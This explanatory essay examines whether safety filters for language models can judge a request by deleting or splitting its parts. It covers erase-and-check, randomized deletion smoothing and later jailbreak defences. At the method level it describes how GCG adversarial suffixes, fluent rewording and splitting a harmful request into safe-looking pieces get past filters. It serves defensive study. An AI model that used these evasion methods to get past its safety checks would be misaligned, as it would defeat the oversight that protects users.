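# Is a request's harmfulness preserved when its parts are deleted or separated?

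## What it means for harmfulness to survive deletion and splitting

A safety filter is a program or model that labels a text harmful or safe. Companies use these filters to catch requests that their language models should not fulfil. Some filters delete words from a request and label what remains. Others label the pieces of a long request, or each message, separately. Each method relies on an assumption about how a text's harmfulness relates to that of its parts, and the two assumptions are easy to confuse.

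Two mild requests will serve as examples throughout:

- "Write a letter that does not insult my neighbour."
- "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour for our comedy sketch."

Suppose the policy forbids insults aimed at a real person, except in comedy or fiction. Both requests are then safe. Deleting "not" from the request for a polite letter leaves "Write a letter that does insult my neighbour". Deleting "for our comedy sketch" from the other request leaves "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour". The deleted words are protective parts, meaning parts of a safe request whose removal makes it harmful.

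### True labels and a filter's verdicts

A harmful request here is one that a model should not fulfil under a stated policy. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour. The models should follow instructions from users and developers, except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safely limited answer.

A request's label may change when the policy changes. Some recent filters are designed for this. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) classify text under a policy that the developer supplies. The filter in *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy of more than 80 risk types, but an operator can adapt the rules, and the filter must tie each decision to the rules active at the time. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that public test sets and filters follow inconsistent policies, more so for requests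 than for answers, and added a "Controversial" label for texts on which reasonable policies differ. So whether a deletion made a request harmful has a definite answer only while the policy stays fixed.

The true label of a request is what the policy implies about it, and a filter's verdict is the label the filter outputs. A false alarm is a safe request labeled harmful, and a miss is a harmful request labeled safe. Researchers seldom have the true label and often use another model's verdict in its place. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which trains filters on labels from the model Sonnet 5, warns that agreement with that model does not establish that a label is accurate. The same caution applies to any experiment on deletion. If a filter labels a fragment harmful, the fragment may be harmful, or the filter may have mislabeled it because of its broken English.

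Policies differ in how much they allow for protective parts. *PL-Guard* (2026) allows for them explicitly, with one condition for requests that seek dangerous instructions and another for requests that mention a sensitive topic in a context such as fiction, history or education. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* has a case close to the sketch letter. If a user asks the model to roast them, the model should generally do so, although a lower-ranking policy discourages abuse. By contrast, a hard boundary rules out helping a user make a bomb.

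*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it classifies the refusal rules that models say they follow. Under an absolute rule, the model refuses everything in a category whatever the framing, while under a conditional rule it refuses by default but complies in specified circumstances. An absolute rule against insults would make the sketch letter harmful even with the phrase "for our comedy sketch". It would not apply to the polite letter, because a request for a letter without insults is outside the category. Strict policies therefore stop a stated purpose from making a request harmless, but it is hard to see how any sensible policy could ignore "not".

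### Monotone harmfulness

Language models read text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A subsequence is what remains of a text after some tokens are deleted and the rest are kept in order. The remaining tokens need not have been adjacent, so "Write letter insult neighbour" is a subsequence of the polite letter. If each of that letter's nine words is one token, it has 2⁹ = 512 subsequences, counting the full text and the empty one. Most are gibberish that requests nothing, so they are safe.

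Monotone harmfulness is the assumption that adding tokens never makes a harmful text safe or, equivalently, that every subsequence of a safe text is safe. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) relied on it in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* for erase-and-check, a filter that deletes tokens and inspects what remains. They stated it as a fundamental property: "Subsequences of safe prompts are also safe."

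To prove that the wordings are equivalent, let x be a subsequence of y, and assume that every text is either harmful or safe.

1. If adding tokens never makes a harmful text safe, and y is safe, then x must be safe, since a harmful x would have made y harmful.
2. If every subsequence of a safe text is safe, and x is harmful, then y must be harmful, since a safe y would have made x safe.

Monotone harmfulness is a stronger assumption than it looks. The words "write", "an", "insulting", "letter", "to", "my" and "neighbour" may well occur in that order somewhere in a long novel, perhaps a hundred pages apart, and the assumption would then make a request to proofread that novel harmful. Because a model's vocabulary of tokens is finite, a theorem of the mathematician Graham Higman applies, and monotone harmfulness implies that harm works like a keyword blocklist. A text would be harmful exactly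 when it contained a token sequence from a finite, though possibly enormous, list, with any amount of other material in the gaps.

Kumar and his co-authors limit the number of deletions with a maximum erase length. This reduces the number of remainders the filter has to inspect, and so the number of safe requests it flags. But as a general claim about texts, the limited assumption is no weaker than the full one, because twenty tokens can be deleted one at a time. If no single deletion ever turned a safe text harmful, no series of deletions could either. The polite letter is a counterexample even when the limit is one word, since only "not" has to be deleted.

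### Closure under combination

The other assumption, closure under combination, is that individually safe pieces always make a safe whole. Depending on the setting, the pieces may be parts of one prompt, turns in a conversation, or requests that someone sends separately before combining the answers.

A harmful request can be split into parts that are each safe. Under the example policy, the sketch letter without its last four words, "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour", is harmful. But "Write an insulting letter" is safe because it names no target, and "Write a letter to my neighbour" is safe because it asks for no insult.

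In practice, the assumptions differ in the errors that follow when they fail. We can set aside a filter's own mistakes by assuming that it labels every text it inspects correctly.

A deletion filter labels a request harmful if the full request, or any remainder it inspects after deleting parts, is harmful. It never misses a harmful request, because it always inspects the full request. Its false alarms are the safe requests with a harmful remainder, and each one violates monotone harmfulness.

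A piecewise filter labels a request harmful if any piece is harmful. It misses every harmful request whose pieces are all safe, and each miss is a failure of closure under combination. It can also flag a safe request when a cut separates a piece from the words that made it harmless. The filter is right every time only if both assumptions hold, meaning that a request is safe exactly when all its pieces are.

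### OR, AND and cancelling

Neither assumption implies the other, as a two-part example shows. Suppose a request may contain part A, part B, both or neither, and nothing else in it affects whether it is harmful.

| A present | B present | OR: either part suffices | AND: harm needs both parts | Cancelling: A is harmful unless B is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | safe | safe | safe |
| yes | no | harmful | safe | harmful |
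| no | yes | harmful | safe | safe |
| yes | yes | harmful | harmful | safe |
| **Monotone harmfulness** | | holds | holds | fails |
| **Closure under combination** | | holds | fails | holds |

A request for an insulting letter and an insulting poem, both addressed to the neighbour, follows the OR pattern. Deleting words from a safe request cannot create a harmful part, and neither can joining requests that contain no harmful part, so both assumptions hold. Conversely, when harm depends only on which parts are present, the two assumptions imply that a request is safe exactly when each of its parts is safe alone, which is the OR pattern extended to any number of parts. A filter can then inspect the parts one by one without losing accuracy.

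Malware detection has long used this picture. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, treat an Android app as a bag of features, such as the permissions it requests, under the usual rule that a bag is malicious if at least one item in it is. Attackers evade many detectors by adding harmless-looking features until these outweigh the malicious ones, as spammers once did by padding messages with harmless words. Herzog and colleagues built a monotone detector, meaning that its score can never fall when someone adds a feature, and none of the five families of attack they tried evaded it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one, given suitable processing of the features.

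The malware result depends on a condition that requests to a language model need not meet. The attacker in that setting may only add material, and the additions must leave the malicious behaviour working, so a harmful app stays harmful. Words added to a request, however, can change what the request is for. If a monotone filter flags "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour", it must also flag the sketch letter, which only adds words to that request. A monotone filter therefore has to get one of the two wrong, however it is designed. Malware researchers know a version of this problem, because a monotone detector cannot count benign features as evidence of innocence. Herzog and colleagues cite earlier work in which the detection rate fell by about 13%, a loss their own design largely avoids.

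The insult and its target follow the AND pattern. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this pattern for AI systems made of several components. In this model, a system has a set of capabilities and rules by which some capabilities jointly produce others. A set is safe if the rules never lead from it to a forbidden capability. The smallest counterexample to closure has a single rule by which two permitted capabilities produce a forbidden one, so each is safe alone but the pair is not. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) reduces the proof to one line of logic, "p₁ and p₂ give q".

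Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, so harmfulness is monotone for capabilities. This follows from the choice to model rules as triggered only by capabilities that are present, which means removing one can never trigger a new rule. The theorem doesn't show that deleting words from a safe request keeps it safe, because the model has no counterpart of "not".

Spera found the AND pattern, a step that needed several capabilities at once, in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure suggests that the pattern is common in tool use, but it doesn't measure how often the pattern leads to harm.

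The cancelling pattern covers both protective parts from the opening. If A is the insulting letter to the neighbour and B is the comedy sketch, A alone is harmful but A with B is safe, so monotone harmfulness fails. Closure under combination still holds, because no two safe combinations in the table join into a harmful one. Together with the AND column, this shows that neither assumption implies the other.

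Real requests can mix the patterns. The full sketch letter has an insult and a target, which are harmful only together, and a purpose that makes the pair safe. Its harm has the form "A and B, unless C", so both assumptions fail in one eleven-word sentence.

### Which observation refutes which assumption

Monotone harmfulness is a claim about all texts, so it is refuted by a single safe text that becomes harmful when someone deletes part of it. The polite letter is such a text, since deleting its "not" makes it harmful, provided that both versions are labeled correctly under one fixed policy. Counting such cases would still be useful, because an assumption that fails once in a million requests may be good enough for a working filter.

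Safe fragments of a harmful whole refute only closure under combination. Deleting "insulting" from "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour" leaves a safe request, which is compatible with monotone harmfulness, the claim that adding words to a harmful text keeps it harmful. The same goes for studies of decomposition, in which someone divides one task into smaller requests and later combines the answers. Harmless pieces that add up to harm are evidence against filters that check each piece separately, but not evidence about whether deleting words from a safe request can leave a harmful one.

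### Where harm might reside

The choice between these assumptions reflects different ideas of what "harmful" describes. One view is that harm is in a part of the text, and other words can hide it from a filter without removing it. Another is that harm is a property of the whole text, because a word like "not" changes the whole request. A third is that harm lies in what the requester becomes able to do, which may depend on several requests and their answers together.

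## The view that harm sits in a part of the text and deletion uncovers it

The idea that harm is in one part of a text fits the attacks that researchers were studying in 2023. That year Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for tokens to add to a harmful request so that a language model will comply with it. The request stays in the prompt word for word, and the added tokens usually read as gibberish. Kumar and colleagues report that 20 of these tokens were enough to get past GPT-3.5 up to 84% of the time.

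The view is hard to fault when an attack only adds nonsense to a request. If an attacker puts six nonsense words after "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour", the letter's purpose and target stay the same, so the longer text breaks the example policy for the same reason as the shorter one. A filter may still mislabel the longer text because its training data contained nothing like it. Deleting the six words restores a text that the filter already labels correctly. The attacker cannot leave out the request itself, because the model has to read it to answer it.

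The defender doesn't need to know which words the attacker added. If there are at most twenty, all at the end of the text, deleting one word at a time from the end will reach the original request within twenty steps.

### Erase-and-check, step by step

Erase-and-check turns this idea into a procedure. It needs a safety filter and a maximum erase length, written d. In its simplest form, suffix mode, it works like this:

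1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder. Then delete the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter labeled any of these texts harmful. Otherwise label it safe.

If each word is one token, the letter with six nonsense words takes seven checks. The seventh is on the original request.

Suffix mode fails if the attacker puts the extra tokens in the middle of the prompt. Insertion mode therefore deletes each unbroken run of up to d tokens in turn, wherever it starts. Infusion mode covers extra tokens scattered through the prompt by deleting each possible set of up to d tokens in turn. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way, and included the mode to show that the method could handle one.

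The number of checks depends heavily on the mode. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and the counts include the check on the full prompt.

| Mode | What it deletes | Number of checks | 15 tokens, up to 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | the last 1 to d tokens | d + 1 | 4 |
| Insertion | any one unbroken run of up to d tokens | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 43 |
| Infusion | any set of up to d tokens | C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) | 576 |

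Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of n. Suffix mode needs few checks however long the prompt is. Infusion mode would need more than 5 × 10²⁰ checks for a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 20 deleted. Insertion mode falls between them, but its number of checks grows roughly as (nd)ᵏ if the attacker may insert k separate blocks.

### The certificate and its proof

Erase-and-check is attractive because it has a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack of a given kind, including attacks not yet invented. In suffix mode, the guarantee is that if the filter labels a harmful prompt P harmful, erase-and-check also labels P + α harmful for any sequence α of at most d tokens.

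To prove this, suppose α has m tokens, where m is at most d. Deleting the last m tokens of P + α leaves P, so P is one of the texts the filter checks. The filter labels P harmful, and one harmful label is enough for erase-and-check to label P + α harmful.

The same argument works in the other two modes, because each permits a deletion that removes exactly the tokens the attacker added. It also works for a filter whose answers vary from run to run. In that case, erase-and-check is at least as likely to flag P + α as the filter is to flag P alone. Averaging over a set of harmful prompts gives the theorem as Kumar and colleagues state it, that erase-and-check's detection rate under attack is at least as high as the filter's detection rate on the bare prompts.

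This makes the guarantee unusually easy to measure, because nobody has to generate an attack. One runs the filter on ordinary harmful prompts and counts how many it catches, and the result holds for every α of up to d tokens.

It also means that the certificate alone doesn't show whether a filter is useful, since a filter that labeled every text harmful would have a perfect one. Readers also need the share of safe prompts that get through.

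### Why one verdict certifies more than a majority

Most certified defences before erase-and-check used randomised smoothing, a method from image recognition. It runs a classifier on many altered copies of an input and takes the majority result. Kumar and colleagues worked out what a majority rule could guarantee if applied to the remainders that erase-and-check produces.

If d is 20, there are 21 texts to check. If the attacker appends 15 tokens, 15 of those texts still contain some of the attacker's tokens, and in the worst case the filter passes all 15. The other six are the intact request and five shortened versions of it. Six is not a majority of 21, so a majority rule can't guarantee that the attack is caught, whereas the one-verdict rule only requires the filter to flag the intact request.

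In general, a majority rule can't certify an addition longer than d/2. It may certify much less, because it also requires the filter to flag shortened versions of the harmful request, and many of those are safe. The longest addition it could certify is at most the smaller of s − 1 and d/2, rounded down, where s is the number of texts the filter flags among the bare request and its remainders. With the insulting letter and a filter that makes no mistakes, s is 1, because deleting the last word leaves "Write an insulting letter to my", which names no target, and the shorter remainders name none either. A majority rule therefore certifies only additions of length zero, while the one-verdict rule certifies all twenty tokens.

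The difference arises because attackers want harmful requests to look safe, and hardly anyone wants the reverse. Kumar and his co-authors therefore gave up any guarantee for safe prompts in exchange for a stronger one for harmful prompts. As a result, ordinary users' safe prompts are more likely to be rejected, since a prompt is rejected if even one remainder is classified as harmful.

### Results from 2023

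Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. They instructed Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, to classify requests, and they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, for the same task. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a public set of 520 short, blunt requests, about 16 tokens long on average.

The Llama 2 filter detected 92% of the 520 harmful prompts, and DistilBERT detected all 120 that were held out of its training. The theorem implies that these are also the certified detection rates. In suffix mode, the Llama 2 version passed at least 97% of 520 safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed at least 98% of 120, at every erase length tested, up to 30.

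In insertion mode, the DistilBERT filter still passed 98.3% of safe prompts with up to 30 tokens deleted, taking about 0.3 seconds per prompt. The Llama 2 filter's accuracy dropped faster as the number of checks rose, and its tests stopped at 12 deleted tokens.

Three faster variants give up the certificate for speed:

- RandEC checks a random sample of the remainders, and with 30% of them it caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the DistilBERT filter.
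- GreedyEC repeatedly deletes whichever token most raises the filter's harmfulness score, and nine rounds of this caught more than 94%.
- GradEC uses the filter's gradients, which measure how its score responds to small changes in the input, to choose what to delete, and it caught 76% after 100 steps.

Without deletion, the same attacks always got past the DistilBERT filter when they were at least 20 tokens long. Deletion works against attacks that leave the request intact.

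These results are weaker evidence about safe prompts. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts for the tests, and the published examples are questions about subjects such as solar energy, Halloween and Marie Curie, with no protective part that a deletion could remove.

### Where monotone harmfulness enters

The certificate's proof does not use the assumption that subsequences of safe prompts are safe. Distinguishing the labels the filter assigns from the true labels helps show where that assumption matters.

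Let F(x) be the filter's verdict on a text x, and let H(x) be x's true label under the policy. Let D(x) be the set containing x and every remainder that the chosen mode permits. Erase-and-check labels x harmful exactly when F(y) is "harmful" for at least one y in D(x).

The certificate then guarantees that if P is in D(x) and F(P) is "harmful", erase-and-check labels x harmful. It relates the filter's verdict on P to erase-and-check's verdict on x and doesn't involve H, so it would hold even for a filter that was wrong about everything.

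H matters only for whether the final label is correct. Suppose the filter is perfect, so that F(x) = H(x) for every text x. Then erase-and-check, like any deletion filter, catches every harmful text and errs only by flagging safe texts that have a harmful remainder. So it labels every text correctly if and only if D(x) contains nothing harmful whenever x is safe. That condition is monotone harmfulness, restricted to the deletions that the mode permits.

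Because suffix mode deletes words only from the end, it never removes "not" from "Write a letter that does not insult my neighbour" while keeping "insult my neighbour". Every remainder is therefore safe, and the request for a polite letter passes. The request for the sketch letter fails because its protective part comes last and is deleted first. Suffix mode needs only the weaker assumption that adding words to the end of a harmful text never makes it safe, but a purpose stated at the end of a request can do exactly that.

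Insertion and infusion modes can both delete any single token, so they need the full assumption. With a perfect filter, they reject both letters.

The certificate even guarantees some of these false alarms. It covers every α of up to d tokens, including "for our comedy sketch", so if the filter flags the insulting letter as harmful, erase-and-check is guaranteed to reject the sketch letter too. Kumar and colleagues' formal model counts everything of the form P + α as an attack on P. Monotone harmfulness justifies calling every such rejection a detection.

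### What the filters learned about fragments

Erase-and-check uses a filter to label hundreds of fragments of a prompt, most of them in broken English. Ordinary filters aren't built to label such fragments, so Kumar and colleagues adapted both of theirs.

For DistilBERT, they deleted tokens from the safe prompts in the training set and added the results as further safe examples. The deletions matched the mode, so a filter meant for suffix mode learned from prompts with their endings removed. They did not do the same with harmful prompts, reasoning that a fragment of a harmful prompt may not be harmful. Each fragment kept the label of the prompt it came from, which is correct only if monotone harmfulness holds for the prompts in the training set.

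Suppose the sketch letter had been one of those safe prompts. Deleting its last four words would have put "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour" into the training set with the label "safe". A filter trained on this example would stop wrongly flagging the sketch letter, but only because it no longer flagged the insulting letter. The insulting letter would also lose its certificate, which applies only to requests that the filter flags when they appear alone.

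The same conflict arises with a monotone filter, and more training data can't remove it. Training on fragments only changes which of the two letters gets the wrong label. The conflict probably never arose with questions about Marie Curie, so the training taught the filter, as intended, that a broken question is still harmless. The conflict would matter much more for a filter trained this way on real traffic, where people explain why they want things.

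The Llama 2 filter needed no training, only an instruction to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or "too short and incomplete". This is sensible for most remainders, because a fragment like "Write an insulting" isn't a request for anything. But the instruction doesn't help when deletion removes a protective part and leaves a complete sentence, as happens with both example letters.

### How small errors add up

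Even if monotone harmfulness held without exception, running a filter many times would cause false alarms. Each check on a safe prompt is another chance for a mistake, and a single mistake is enough for the prompt to be flagged as harmful.

Suppose the filter wrongly flags a safe text 0.1% of the time, independently on each check, and a prompt is rejected if any check flags it. The chance of rejecting a safe prompt after N checks is then 1 − 0.999ᴺ. Suffix mode with d = 20 takes 21 checks, so it would reject about 2% of safe prompts. Infusion mode takes 576 checks for a 15-token prompt with up to three tokens deleted, so it would reject about 44% of safe prompts of that length.

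The next table compares this calculation with Kumar and colleagues' measurements for DistilBERT in infusion mode. The number of checks and the predicted pass rate are for a prompt of 15 tokens, close to the average length in their tests.

| Most tokens deleted | Checks | Measured time per prompt | Safe prompts passed, measured | Safe prompts passed, predicted from independent 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
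| 0 | 1 | 0.01 s | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 121 | 0.32 s | 100% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 1,941 | 4.59 s | 100% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 9,949 | 28.11 s | 99.2% | 0.005% |

DistilBERT did far better than the calculation predicts. With up to six tokens deleted, it wrongly rejected one safe prompt in 120. If its errors were independent, that would require an error rate below one in a million per check, which is implausible for a small classifier. The errors are more likely correlated, because the remainders of one prompt share most of their words and a filter that is right about one tends to be right about the others. DistilBERT had also been trained on fragments. The calculation, which assumes independent errors, is best taken as a warning about filters without such training. Llama 2's faster decline in insertion mode fits that reading.

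Running time was the tighter limit in practice. Deleting six tokens instead of four raised the time per prompt from under five seconds to almost half a minute, though the requests were only a line long.

A better filter reduces false alarms caused by random errors but increases those caused by losing protective parts. It is more likely to flag "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour" as harmful, which makes erase-and-check more likely to reject the request for the sketch letter.

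### When the request is no longer intact

The certificate behind a figure like 92% applies only if the prompt still contains the whole harmful request, with its tokens in their original order. The attacker may only add tokens, in places that the mode covers and within the erase length. If the attacker rewords the request, deleting tokens can't restore the original, and the theorem doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the harmful prompt as a subject for future work.

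In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested the erase-and-check defence on six open-weight models, using fluent prompts that had no added part to remove. The average attack success rate was 13.16%, compared with 13.33% with no defence.

That narrows the view behind the certificate but doesn't contradict the certificate itself, which never covered such prompts. A model can understand a harmful request in many wordings, so even if the text must contain the request for the model to answer it, deletion may not be able to isolate it.

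### Random deletion with a vote

Voting can cover changed words as well as added ones. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each element of a sequence at random with a fixed probability p, runs a classifier on what remains, repeats this many times, and takes the most common verdict. The certificate covers any combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

It may seem odd that deletion alone can protect against substitution. The reason is that two texts which differ in a few places have a long subsequence in common, and random deletion often reduces both of them to the same fragment. If r tokens differ, the chance that all of them are deleted is at least pʳ, and in that case the classifier can't tell the two texts apart. The share of votes for a verdict can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. With two labels and a simple majority, a verdict that received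 a share μ of the votes on the original text survives r edits as long as

μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, which means r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) / log p.

Even when the vote is unanimous (μ = 1), the guarantee covers only a few edits unless the deletion rate p is high. It covers one edit when half the tokens are deleted, six when 90% are deleted, and 68 when 99% are deleted. A long file can remain recognisable after losing 99% of its contents, but a 15-token request that loses 90% of its tokens has only one or two left.

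So it makes sense that Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware. On whole program files, it reached a certified accuracy of 91% against edits of up to 128 bytes, using about a thousand runs of the classifier per file. Checking every possible edit would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

Voting also relies on a weaker assumption about fragments. Erase-and-check treats one harmful remainder as proof that the whole text is harmful. RS-Del needs only that most fragments of a safe text look as if they came from a safe text, so a few harmful ones among thousands don't change the verdict. Like DistilBERT, its classifier learns from fragments that carry the label of the original, but here files of both classes are subject to deletion, and the label it assigns is a guess about the fragment's source. Lowering the vote threshold for the malicious class extends that class's guarantees but causes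 more false alarms, which brings the method somewhat closer to the rule that one harmful fragment is enough.

*CERT-ED* (2024) applied the same random deletion to text, token by token, and extended it to more than two labels. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varied the deletion rate with the length of the text, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words before a classifier mislabels them. On four language tasks, this increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of accuracy. The number of possible edited texts grows exponentially with the number of permitted edits, so this gain corresponds to a more modest increase in permitted edits.

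Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, describe Certified Semantic Smoothing, a method that hides randomly chosen tokens from the model instead of deleting them, so that the rest keep their positions. They also train the model to cope with the gaps. They report that when each vote kept 70% of the tokens, GCG attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time, against 84.2% with no defence and 12.4% with erase-and-check. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, against 88.5% for erase-and-check. They also report certificates that cover 14.6 changed tokens on average.

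The certificates can't be sound, although the attack results may well be. If each vote keeps 70% of the tokens, any given token takes part in 70% of the votes, so changing that one token could in principle reverse the majority. The RS-Del formula likewise certifies no edits when 30% of the tokens are deleted. The error is in the last line of the proof. It derives the condition that the winning label's lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that a vote includes none of the changed tokens, but the theorem states the weaker condition 1 − 2ρ. With one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the correct condition requires a lead above 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1.

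### Deleting to find the request, then judging more than the fragment

Other successors keep the idea that a harmful request can be extracted from the surrounding text, but they don't judge harmfulness from the extracted fragment alone.

The clearest case is *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), in which a small model marks each word of a prompt as one to keep or discard. The model was trained on about 221,000 examples in which other language models had reduced a prompt to its main intention. The words it keeps go into the answering model's system prompt (its background instructions) as a statement of what the user wants, and the answering model also receives the original prompt unchanged. If the small model dropped "for our comedy sketch" from the sketch letter, the answering model would still receive the phrase in the original prompt and could take it into account.

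On the public test set JailbreakBench, with three models and four kinds of attack, the average attack success rate was 35% with no defence, 4% with erase-and-check and 1% with SecurityLingua. The difference in side effects was larger:

| | Erase-and-check | SecurityLingua |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 4% | 1% |
| Harmless exam questions that GPT-4 refused | 3.8% | 0% |
| Extra tokens per prompt | about 9,000 | 32 |
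| Extra time per prompt, checks run one after another | 4.2 s | 0.025 s |

The erase-and-check in this comparison tested 20 randomly chosen variants of each prompt, so it was closer to RandEC than to the certified version. The harmless questions came from science, mathematics and general knowledge tests, whose questions rarely contain a purpose or an exception for the small model to delete. So the 0% is good evidence that SecurityLingua leaves ordinary questions alone, but much weaker evidence about requests like the sketch letter. SecurityLingua has no certificate either, and it depends on the small model finding the right words and the answering model drawing the right conclusion.

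Two other defences remove material without judging the prompt by the most harmful text left after a deletion. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) looks for an added suffix and either strips it or warns of it before the prompt reaches the model. This approach stays closest to the attack that made the view persuasive. *SafePTR* (2025), for models that take images as well as text, works inside the model. It removes the tokens whose internal representations are furthest from those of a safety instruction, then restores harmless features in later layers, because deletion can remove information the model needs.

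The most recent successor, SENTINEL, looks for the request by comparing the prompt with the answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reactivating Alignment* that the answer tends to be about what the attacker wanted, however the harmful request is disguised. While the model is writing, SENTINEL matches short stretches of the prompt with similar stretches of the answer, and builds several subsequences from the tokens that match best, some stricter than others. It scores each subsequence by how strongly it activates the model's internal signal for refusing, and stops the answer if the average score exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues set this threshold two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, which should let about 97.5% of those through. Attack success fell to about 5% or less on models as different as Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

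Averaging deliberately departs from the one-verdict rule, as does the detector described in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026). That detector requires evidence of harm from several stretches of text together, because detectors that react to single keywords raise false alarms on harmless conversations. Both designs protect a safe request against one misleading fragment, but they offer less protection when all the fragments are misleading in the same way. If every subsequence SENTINEL extracted from the sketch letter kept "insulting letter" and "neighbour" but left out the comedy sketch, the average would be as misleading as any single score.

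## The view that harm depends on the whole text

On a rival view, harm belongs to the whole text, because phrases such as "not" and "for our comedy sketch" change what the other words ask for. Deleting them produces a different request, whose label may be no evidence of whether the original is harmful. This objection also applies to a filter that averages over several fragments, since it still judges fragments. Linguists have studied how deletion affects sentences, and much of their work applies to requests.

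### Meaning depends on the parts but is not a sum of them

The view may seem to conflict with the principle of compositionality, a basic principle of linguistics which holds that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) traces the best-known argument for the principle to the logician Gottlob Frege. The argument is that people understand new sentences, and they could do so by working out the meaning from familiar words and grammar. Similarly, most of the requests that safety filters receive are new.

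The principle also has a mathematical form. Let m(e) be the meaning of an expression e, and let F be a grammatical rule that joins the expressions e₁ to eₖ. Then some rule G gives the meaning of the result:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

G doesn't have to add anything up. When F attaches "not" to a verb, G reverses the meaning. G can also depend on which part goes where, as in these two requests, which use the same ten words:

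- "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour about my apology."
- "Write an apology to my neighbour about my insulting letter."

Of the two requests, only the one for an insulting letter breaks the example policy. A filter that counted words would have to give both the same label, even though the meaning of each is fully determined by its words and how they are combined.

Compositionality doesn't settle whether a request's harm is the sum of the harm in its parts. By itself it rules out very little, since Janssen proved in 1983 that one can make any assignment of meanings compositional by changing the grammatical rules. To find out what a deletion does, we have to look at how particular words work.

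The meaning of a sentence may not settle whether a request is harmful either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* points out that sentence meaning in a compositional language can't depend directly on the speaker's intentions or on what someone said earlier, but a policy may take both into account. The child-safety practitioners in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) found it hard to say, without knowing the context, which chatbot answers would harm vulnerable young people. They suggested that the chatbot ask for the context instead of guessing.

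### Deletion can widen a statement or narrow it

If "I own a brown dog" is true, then "I own a dog" is also true. Deleting "brown" widens the statement, because it is then true in more situations. But the same deletion narrows "I do not own a brown dog", which doesn't imply "I do not own a dog", since I may own a black one.

Linguists call a context upward entailing if making a term in it more general preserves truth, as in "I own a …", and downward entailing if making the term more specific does, as in "I do not own a …". Most contexts are upward entailing. Besides "not", the words that create downward entailing contexts include "no", "few", "lack", "fail", "prohibit", "without" and "except", according to *Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007). In the paper's example, from a news report, the fact that nobody has confirmed a locally acquired case of rabies for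 two years doesn't imply that nobody has confirmed a case of rabies.

Two negative words can cancel each other. "Write a letter without insulting my neighbour" is safe, but "Do not write a letter without insulting my neighbour" requires any letter to include an insult. So a filter can't always treat "without" as a sign of safety.

Some deletions neither widen nor narrow a statement. In MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, these cases get relations of their own:

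| Words deleted | Example | How the original relates to what is left |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | red car → car | The original implies it |
| "not" | didn't sleep → did sleep | Exactly one of them is true |
| "refused to" | refused to fight → fought | They can't both be true |
| "former" | former student → student | They can't both be true |
| "alleged" | alleged spy → spy | Neither implies or excludes the other |

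One of their worked examples starts from "We were not permitted to smoke". Deleting "permitted to" leaves "We did not smoke", ignoring small adjustments such as "were" to "did". They treat this as following from the original, on the generous assumption that people smoke only where they are allowed to. Deleting "not" then leaves "We smoked", which contradicts "We did not smoke". Both deletions are only a word or two long, but only the first preserves the truth of the statement.

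MacCartney and Manning's program NatLog shows that a general rule about deletion can easily go wrong. From 69 training examples, it learned that deleting a modifier in an upward entailing context is valid, so it wrongly inferred that a former student is a student.

### From statements to requests

We can compare requests, which are neither true nor false, by the answers that would fulfil them. We call a request harmful if every answer that would fulfil it breaks the policy. It isn't enough for some of those answers to break it, because an insulting letter would break the policy and fulfil "Write a letter", and nobody would call that request harmful.

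If a deletion widens A, any acceptable answer in the old set is still in the new one, so a safe request stays safe. For example, deleting "polite" from "Write a polite letter to my neighbour" only adds to the letters that satisfy the request. For deletions like this, monotone harmfulness follows from logic alone, which explains why it looks plausible for ordinary descriptive words.

The argument fails if the deletion narrows A. "Write a polite or insulting letter to my neighbour" is safe on this definition because a polite letter fulfils it, but deleting "polite or" leaves only insulting letters. The argument also fails if the deletion replaces A with a different set, as when "not" is deleted from the request for a polite letter.

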